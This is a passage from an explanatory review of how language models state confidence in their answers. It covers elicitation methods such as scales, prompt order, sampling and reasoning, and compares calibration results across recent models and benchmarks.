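| Are answers with a given score right that often? | ECE, with a reliability diagram | 0.13 | 0 |
| How close are the probabilities to the outcomes overall? | Brier score | 0.2005 | 0.1875 |
| Do right answers score higher than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.588 | 0.5 |
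| How accurate are the answers above a threshold? | Coverage–accuracy curve | 80% right at 60% coverage | 75% right at full coverage only |
| Does a model rank outlets as a set of experts does? | Spearman's ρ | Does not apply | Does not apply |

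## Asking for the score

The same model can give the same answer different scores, depending on how someone asks. The user has to choose a scale, when to ask for the score, and whether the model should reason first, offer several guesses or reply more than once. If the service returns token probabilities, the user can also choose to use those instead of asking for a number.

### Written numbers or token probabilities

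Kadavath and colleagues found that preference training harms the calibration of token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked preference-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, to write the probability that their answers were correct. On three question-answering tests, these stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling, and often had about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

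Later studies disagreed about which kind of score is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that token confidence depends on the text before the answer, which may explain the disagreement. A chat model might answer a bare question with a whole sentence, so "Canberra" is an unlikely first word, but it becomes a likely one when the model is told to give only a short guess.

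Kim and Kang used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a probability in one reply, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong mark fixed. They calculated the token confidence of that same answer after the bare question, and again after the full prompt that had produced it. Each time they computed the gap between the two kinds of score:

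gap = ECE(stated confidence) − ECE(token confidence)

Stated confidence is the same both times, so any change in the gap comes from token confidence. The absolute gap averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the full prompt changed the gap by an average of 0.287, nearly as much. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which score had the lower ECE.

Token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the full prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. It also ranked the answers better after the full prompt. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, passing that of stated confidence, which stayed at 0.702.

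The shift of 0.287 depends on starting from a bare question. When Kim and Kang started from an instruction to give only a short guess, they found a shift of 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no statistically clear reversals. When the models picked a lettered option instead of writing an answer, which score was better by AUROC never changed. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the main effect, but the study did not cover closed models or models that reason before they answer.

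The marking rule also affected the ECE gap. Accepting only exact matches with the reference answer changed the gap by 0.181 when confidence was calculated after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the full prompt. Kim and Kang advise anyone using token confidence to decide whether to show a model's own answer to calculate it after the prompt that produced the answer. Any threshold should be set with that same prompt.

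### The scale

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asked five models to state their confidence in their answers on eight tests as a percentage. Most scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52, and its AUROC of 0.513 means that its scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

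Newer models still tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, given to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. With more random sampling, at a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five.

Dai and Wang then compared five scales: 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. Their main measure, *meta-d′*, shows how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If H is the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold, and F is the share of wrong answers above it,

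meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have confidence above the threshold, meta-d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.366. A value of 0 means high confidence is equally common among right and wrong answers.

The 0–20 scale had the highest meta-d′ for all seven models compared, but the gains over 0–100 were small. Meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the differences between scales may come from the thresholds, which were 0.9 and 0.95 on a converted range of 0 to 1. On the 0–10 scale only a 10 is above 0.9, while on the 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 are. The 0–20 scale is worth trying on a sample, but I don't expect it to fix a poor set of scores.

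Unusual ranges made things worse. To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted a score c on a scale from l to u with the formula

converted score = (c − l) / (u − l)

If a model writes 90 regardless of the scale, its rescaled confidence is 0.90 on a 0–100 scale but 0.75 on a 60–100 scale. When Dai and Wang used the 60–100 scale, the models kept writing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of scores were clearly outside the range, depending on the model.

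The choice between 0–1 and 0–100 mostly matters for the software that reads the replies. A reply of "1" means certainty on the first scale and 1% on the second, so the software should use the scale from the prompt rather than infer it from the number. Kim and Kang's context effect appeared on both scales.

Models can also state their confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared percentages with seven labels from "very low" to "very high". Six open chat models rated all four options of each MMLU question separately, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Labels gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than percentages for five of the six models, but calibration was still very poor. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had an ECE of 0.46 with labels and 0.68 with percentages.

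Labels also must be converted to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced theirs evenly, so "high" became 0.83 and "very high" became 1. Another researcher could reasonably set "very high" to 0.95 and get a different ECE from the same replies. Asking for a number avoids this choice, so it is the better default when the user needs a probability.

### Before or after the answer

Most prompts ask for the answer first and the score second. A score given before the answer is a forecast of whether the model will succeed, and it cannot reflect the wording of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports evidence from inside a model that the signal behind the written score emerges after the answer, not when the answer begins.

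The user can ask for the answer and the score in one reply or ask for the score separately. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate request after the answer, asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The prompt defined 0, 70 and 100, with 70 meaning "moderately confident".

Xiong and colleagues put the model's answer in a new chat and asked the model how likely it was that the answer was correct. Of the prompting methods they tried on GPT-4, this one had the most consistent advantage over simply asking for an answer and a confidence score. However, it doubles the number of requests, and no method was best on every test.

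A new chat also has the benefit of removing the earlier conversation. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) showed a model the same partial solution in a baseline set-up and with added context, and asked for its confidence each time. The model's scores were higher on average with the added context. A threshold that works on isolated questions may therefore accept too many answers in a long conversation.

### One guess or several

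A prompt can ask for several guesses with a probability for each, such as "Canberra 70%, Sydney 25%, Melbourne 5%". This is meant to make a model less likely to write 95% for its first guess, because it also has to consider alternatives. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one, ECE was lower on two tests, SciQ and TruthfulQA, but higher on a third, TriviaQA.

Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses worked best among their prompts for GPT-3.5. Across five tests, it gave an average ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one answer. The advantage was less clear for GPT-4, where moving the answer to a new chat worked more consistently.

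The probabilities a model states for competing answers should add up to no more than 100%, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites work in which the total often exceeded 100% and overconfidence remained. Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100% but changes the scores, so a user who does this should say so.

Jhang tested a different method, in which a model gives five estimates of the probability of one statement and a weight for each. The final score is the weighted average of the estimates. Each test item had a short description of a situation, a statement about it, and two pieces of new information. Human annotators had labelled one piece as making the statement more likely and the other as making it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely.

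The model gave a probability after each piece of information, in separate conversations. If p₊ is the probability after the supporting information and p₋ the probability after the opposing information, the average movement in the right direction is

movement = (p₊ − p₋) / 2

Asking for five estimates made extreme scores (5% or lower, or 95% or higher) much less common, but it also made the models respond less to the new information.

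| Model | Extreme scores, one estimate | Extreme scores, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

The two small models also moved their estimates in the wrong direction more often when they gave five estimates instead of one. With supporting information, Qwen3-8B did so on 14% of items when it gave one estimate and 34% when it gave five. These results show that less extreme scores can come from a model that responds less to the evidence. The dataset has no correct probabilities, so it can't be used to tell which method is better calibrated.

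### Reasoning before the score

Asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers without improving its scores. Xiong and colleagues found that, with this kind of reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064 because its accuracy was close to 100%, but since every answer had the same score, the scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

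In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saw similarly mixed effects from six prompting methods, which improved calibration overall but also triggered overconfidence. An ECE from a reasoning prompt is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and a ranking measure such as AUROC.

Reasoning before answering can change the scores. In a smaller experiment, Jhang had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, write two to four sentences of reasoning before giving a probability. The share of extreme scores fell from 13.3% to 8.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 18.0% to 10.7% for GPT-4.1 mini. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so the reasoning setting is part of how the user asked for the score.

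### One reply or the average of many

Averaging over several replies can mean at least three things. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital five times. It answers "Canberra" three times, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 80%, and "Sydney" twice, with 70% and 60%.

- The average stated confidence in "Canberra" is (90 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 83%.
- The agreement is the share of replies that give "Canberra", which is 3 / 5 = 60%.
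- The weighted agreement is the total confidence behind "Canberra" divided by the total confidence in all the replies, which is 250 / 380 = 66%.

The first figure ignores the two replies that disagree, which are good evidence that the model is unsure.

Xiong and colleagues tested agreement among five GPT-3.5 replies, each with reasoning, as a measure of confidence. Compared with the confidence stated in a single reply with reasoning, it raised the average AUROC across five tests from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, while on professional law questions it rose only from 0.522 to 0.656. Wrong calculations tend to give different results each time, but a model that has learned something false about the law can repeat it in every reply.

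They also varied the questions instead of just repeating them. Paraphrasing gave an average AUROC of 0.692, and adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ..." gave 0.696. Simple repetition ranked answers better than either. More replies helped at first, but the gains became marginal as the number grew towards 13. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of replies. With five replies, an answer that appears at least once can have only five possible agreement scores, so many scores are tied.

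Adding stated confidence to agreement can help, but not reliably. On GPT-4, agreement weighted by stated confidence had the best AUROC on five of six tests. On the sixth, GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, while plain agreement reached 0.844. Xiong and colleagues also tried fitting probabilities to the order in which GPT-4 listed its guesses across replies. This gave an average ECE of 0.069, against 0.120 for plain agreement, with almost the same AUROC. I would start with plain agreement, because it is simple and does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

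### Whose answer the model rates

Chat software labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test whether models favour their own answers. They placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

On MMLU, the six open models scored an answer higher when it appeared in the conversation as their own. The average increase was 18 percentage points when they stated scores as percentages, 27 when they used word labels and 16 with Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). With percentages, the increase was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 for Qwen3 30B. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the effect came from where the answer stood in the conversation and not from the models having chosen it.

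As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for the score. This lowered ECE by 0.18 on average when the models gave scores as percentages. But three of every four answers in this test were wrong, and the models were very overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their scores would have lowered ECE. The result doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions a model usually gets right, the same change could make its scores too low.

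Kim and Kang inserted an answer from elsewhere where the model's own guess would have been, without saying who had written it, and let the model write only the probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct answer got on average 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got the same score as the wrong one in 46% of pairs and a lower score in 22%. The models could reject obvious nonsense, giving answers taken from unrelated questions an average score of only 0.183.

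The wording of the answer had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, as "USA" and "United States" would be for the same country. Replacing the first form on the list with the dataset's main form raised confidence by 0.114, although both were correct. When the models answered correctly, their wording matched the main form in 77% of cases and the first listed form in 18%. The models seem to have stated higher confidence when the wording was familiar.

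The models also favoured their own wrong answers when those answers weren't labelled as theirs. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Presenting an answer as the user's may remove the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, but the model can still favour the answer it would have given. When one model is used to check another, a confidence threshold set on the checker's own answers may therefore not suit the other model's answers.

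### Rewording the prompt, the answer or the evidence

Stated confidence can stay much the same when the prompt changes slightly. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of scoring confidence on 11 models and four sets of questions. They used ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores whenever the answer kept the same meaning. Their robustness measure is

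robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the scores across prompts

Averaged over the models, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.99 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.98 on PopQA (factual questions), so a typical score varied by only one or two percentage points. The changes tested were mild, and the result gives little evidence about the effect of changing the scale or asking for several guesses.

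Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question under one prompt. Stated confidence was again almost constant across answers with the same meaning, but it also barely changed across answers with different meanings. The researchers measured sensitivity as how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, sensitivity was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

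This stability does not necessarily contradict the 0.114 effect of spelling in Kim and Kang's study, because the two studies used different kinds of rewording. Xia and colleagues compared answers that a model had produced itself, while Kim and Kang supplied forms that the models seldom used. A user who scores only a model's own answers therefore has less reason to worry about spelling than one who scores answers from a database.

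Scores that don't depend on the answer given can still do well on standard measures. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They gave each answer a score equal to its question's chance, whether or not that answer was right. These scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such scores would help a user decide which questions to send to an expert, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

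The wording of evidence also affects how models respond to it. Jhang presented the same new information after "Here is something else you learned" or after "Someone said that". The second wording reduced movement in the right direction by 2.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for OLMo-2-7B and 5.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The reduction was statistically clear in 13 of the 15 model set-ups in the full study, where it ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points.

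A sensible person would also give hearsay less weight, and the dataset can't show how large the discount should be. But the hearsay wording also made the models move in the wrong direction more often. OLMo-2-7B did so 22.1% of the time, up from 16.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 11.7% of the time, up from 9.2%. The wording mainly weakened the effect of supporting information for OLMo-2-7B and of opposing information for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone comparing scores for different claims should introduce all the evidence in the same way, unless its source is part of what they want to test.

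### A model prompt and what to record

The following prompt is for a new conversation, after the model has already answered the question. It doesn't say who wrote the answer.

> Question: [the exact question]
>
> Proposed answer: [the exact answer]
>
> How likely is the proposed answer to be correct? Choose a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Among answers that you score 70, about 70% should be correct. Reply only with "Confidence: NN".

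Defining a score of 70 as a frequency makes it easier to check than a phrase like "moderately confident". Dividing a 0–100 score by 100 gives a probability, though a user who mainly wants to rank answers could try a 0–20 scale. None of these studies tested this exact wording, so it needs testing on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it.

Software also has to find the score in the reply, and small differences in its rules can change how many replies it can read. With Jhang's first rule, the software could read only 77% of Qwen3-8B's initial replies and 58% of OLMo-2-7B's. A revised rule, which took the last answer in each reply, raised these to 100% and 98.9%. Some of the earlier failures happened because the models wrote a draft answer before the final one.

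For someone else to reproduce a score, the record should include:

- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting and any program that ran the model, since such a program may add hidden instructions
- the full text of every prompt, including system instructions and any earlier conversation
- the range of the scale, the meaning of its end points and any conversion of words or numbers
- the exact answer the model rated, where it came from, and whether it appeared in the user's message or the model's reply
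- whether the score came before or after the answer, and in the same reply or a separate one
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of guesses and replies, and the formula for combining them
- the raw replies, the rule for reading them, and the number of retries and failures
- the rule for marking answers right or wrong
- for token confidence, the full text before the answer and the formula for combining the token probabilities

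## How well stated confidence tracks accuracy in recent models

Recent language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, especially on hard questions. On easy questions, many state too little confidence. Right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the size of the gap varies a lot between models and tasks.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from mid-2025, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The models answered six sets of questions in English and gave probabilities from 0 to 1. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points.

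Those two averages are hard to reproduce. If every question counts equally, the per-model results printed in the study give about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which is still a nine-point gap. The gap varies widely between the question sets, as these averages over the 11 models show.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
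| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

For HaluEval, unlike the other datasets, the researchers supplied the answers, 52% of which were correct, and told each model that it had written them. OpenAI's o3 gave these answers an average confidence of 54%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 96%, with an ECE of 0.45.

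How hard a set of questions is also depends on the model. GPT-4o answered 36% of 86 logic puzzles correctly but stated 86% confidence, which was far too high. On the same puzzles, o3 answered 97% correctly and stated 82% confidence, which was too low.

### The hard-easy effect

People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and are underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same effect in larger language models, while smaller ones were overconfident at every level of difficulty. Michael and colleagues nevertheless present the effect as a new finding for AI.

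The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose a model's confidence moves half as far:

confidence = 0.75 + 0.5 × (accuracy − 0.75)

This model is underconfident on questions it usually gets right, stating 85% confidence when its accuracy is 95%, and overconfident on questions it usually gets wrong, stating 55% when its accuracy is 35%. At 75% accuracy it also states 75%, so it has no general tendency to exaggerate. This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes the children of very tall parents shorter than their parents on average.

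Under this account, a test made of hard questions will make almost any model look overconfident. Overconfidence figures from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests are about equally hard for the models concerned. The nine-point average also depends on the difficulty of the six sets, which were not chosen to match what people ordinarily ask. Michael and colleagues accept that hard questions explain part of the overconfidence, but they think it also arises because a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that something is missing. Their averages can't show how much each cause contributes.

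### Lifespan questions with a known probability

The six sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions differ in the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

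The US Social Security Administration's life tables give qᵢ, the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that a person who has reached age a survives to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_{a+1}) × … × (1 − q_{i−1})

and the chance that the person dies within r years of a guess k is

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

For a guess of 78 and a margin of five years, the formula adds up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. This gives each reply a true probability, so the researchers could compare the stated confidence with it directly instead of waiting for a right or wrong outcome.

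When the margin widened from one year to 20, mean confidence rose by only 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true chance rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. This is much as the regression account predicts.

The five models sold as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were hardly better. The average chance of being right was 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, and the highest possible was 56.8%. The advantage came almost entirely from their stated confidence, which had an average correlation with the true probability of 0.94, against 0.48 for the chat models.

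The life tables are public, so a model could have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every reply for specific values from the tables. It reported strong evidence of such values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from o3, but in under 1% from the two Claude reasoning models. In replies without such evidence, the two Claude models had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071, while the chat models ranged from 0.084 to 0.270. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. Model size and age might explain some of it, because the chat group included the 2024 model Claude Haiku 3 and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

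### Confidence Bench and the meaning of "best-calibrated"

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. There were 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
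- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- single words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each model answered every question three times. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25% confidence. As a reference point, one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, though one person can't represent people in general.

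The paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because its Brier score was the lowest before rounding. But a Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. The last column of the table below is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score each model would have got if it had stated its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score of a constant |
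|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

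GPT-5 at standard effort had the lowest ECE of any model, at 0.067, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.069. Both figures varied by about 0.01 between runs, so they don't show which of the two is better calibrated. The human tester's ECE was lower still, though with only 200 answers even a perfectly calibrated person would get an ECE of several hundredths. The paper is right that accuracy doesn't determine calibration, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy but ECEs of 0.124 and 0.198.

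Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score. Gemini got more answers right, but Claude gained more from its confidence scores, which improved on stating the same confidence for every answer by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. This constant confidence, used in the last column, is a fairer baseline than 0.1875, the Brier score of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 had a worse Brier score than that guesser, but its confidence scores were better than a constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scores were about as good as a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse.

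On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence. It could also mean that some wrong options were easy to rule out, in which case the questions were not quite unknowable.

### Whether reasoning before the answer helps

The models compared on LifeEval differed in more than reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more closely matched models. It paired six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons, one for each pair on each set.

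The count of 33 may be slightly too high. The printed results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical in every column to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other pairings still clearly favour the reasoning models. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 72% and an ECE of 0.129. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek's own reasoning model. It had an accuracy of 73% and an ECE of 0.042, so the small difference in accuracy can't explain its better calibration.

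Yoon and colleagues then edited this model's reasoning and asked for a new answer and score. Accuracy on TriviaQA was between 70% and 73% in every condition.

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 |
| Without the final assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 |
| Without alternatives, dead ends and corrections | 0.161 |
| None | 0.150 |

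Removing the model's remarks about its own confidence from its reasoning had little effect on calibration, but removing the alternatives it had considered did a lot of harm. The remaining text then contained only steps in favour of the answer, and expected calibration error (ECE) was no better than with no reasoning at all. GPT-4.1 made both edits, so part of the harm may come from text unlike anything the model would have written. Making models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning did not reliably improve calibration either.

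In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, though accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Across all the questions, confidence in right answers stayed at about 95% with reasoning, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

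Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also tested this model in *Thinking Out Loud*, and their results depended on the kind of question. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the ordinary Qwen model had an ECE of 0.752 and answered 10% correctly, while the reasoning version had an ECE of 0.240 and answered 66% correctly. A third model, trained further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct results, had an ECE of 0.183. But on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the reasoning version had a higher ECE than the ordinary model (0.702 against 0.623), and both answered fewer than 8% of the questions correctly.

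Part of the SimpleQA result may come from which questions each model answered. Across SimpleQA and another factual test, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning version 76 times. ECE was calculated only on the questions a model attempted, so the reasoning version's figure includes many that the ordinary model skipped. Failing to decline those questions is a different fault from stating too much confidence in the same answer. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did not show the problem in its ECE, which was 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company.

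Several other studies found that longer reasoning worsened calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that going from low to high reasoning effort raised ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. It also reports that confidence rose with effort on questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Because this sample excludes correct answers, it can't show any benefit from higher confidence on those. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models chose the correct level 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. With a search tool, accuracy reached 89.3%. This is weaker evidence about models' confidence in their own answers, because the task was to judge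 experts' confidence.

Newer models also give mixed results. *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence score before and after they solved each problem. The later score was often better, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's was worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. In Confidence Bench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. High effort brought no further improvement, and the gain from low to standard is not much larger than the variation between runs.

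On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with better calibration. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several correct solutions, and only those that reasoned at length lowered their confidence as the problems got harder. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason with images are better calibrated on questions about them.

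Most of these results make sense if reasoning helps calibration when it turns up a rival answer or a mistake. A model working through a calculation has a fair chance of finding one, but if it has never learned an obscure fact, further reasoning may only add support for its first guess. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to check calibration separately on factual questions before relying on a reasoning model's scores.

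### Larger models

Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, the larger model of each generation had the lower (better) Brier score in the Claude and Gemini families. They say this was true of every family they tested, but GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) both had lower scores than the full GPT-5 at low effort (0.141).

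Larger models also get more answers right, which by itself lowers their Brier scores, and their advantage partly disappears on ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher ECE (0.141) than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.110), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ECE (0.198) than the smaller Flash (0.188). A larger model's stated confidence may therefore match its accuracy no better than a smaller model's does.

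### Figures for newer models

All 11 models in Michael and colleagues' study now have successors, as do the leading models in Confidence Bench and the open models that provided most of the evidence on reasoning. The exact figures are therefore out of date, but there is no obvious reason to think the hard-easy effect has disappeared. Developers rarely publish calibration results, so figures for newer models come mainly from outside tests.

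Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* provides a long public record. It is a set of 2,500 expert questions, and its leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and calibration error. The error is a root mean square over bins of similar confidence:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ_b (n(b)/N) × (accuracy(b) − confidence(b))² )

Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so this figure is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results as of 18 February 2026.

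| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

When the test first appeared, models scored below 10%, with RMS calibration errors above 80 points. By the leaderboard's update of 17 September 2026, the most accurate model scored 54.8%, with an error of 39 points. Some of the drop in error comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that always states 90% confidence has a smaller error when it gets more answers right. The second-placed model had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of only 20 points. Its mean confidence was therefore at most 66.5%, since the RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition with an accuracy of 46.1%, has no calibration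 figure.

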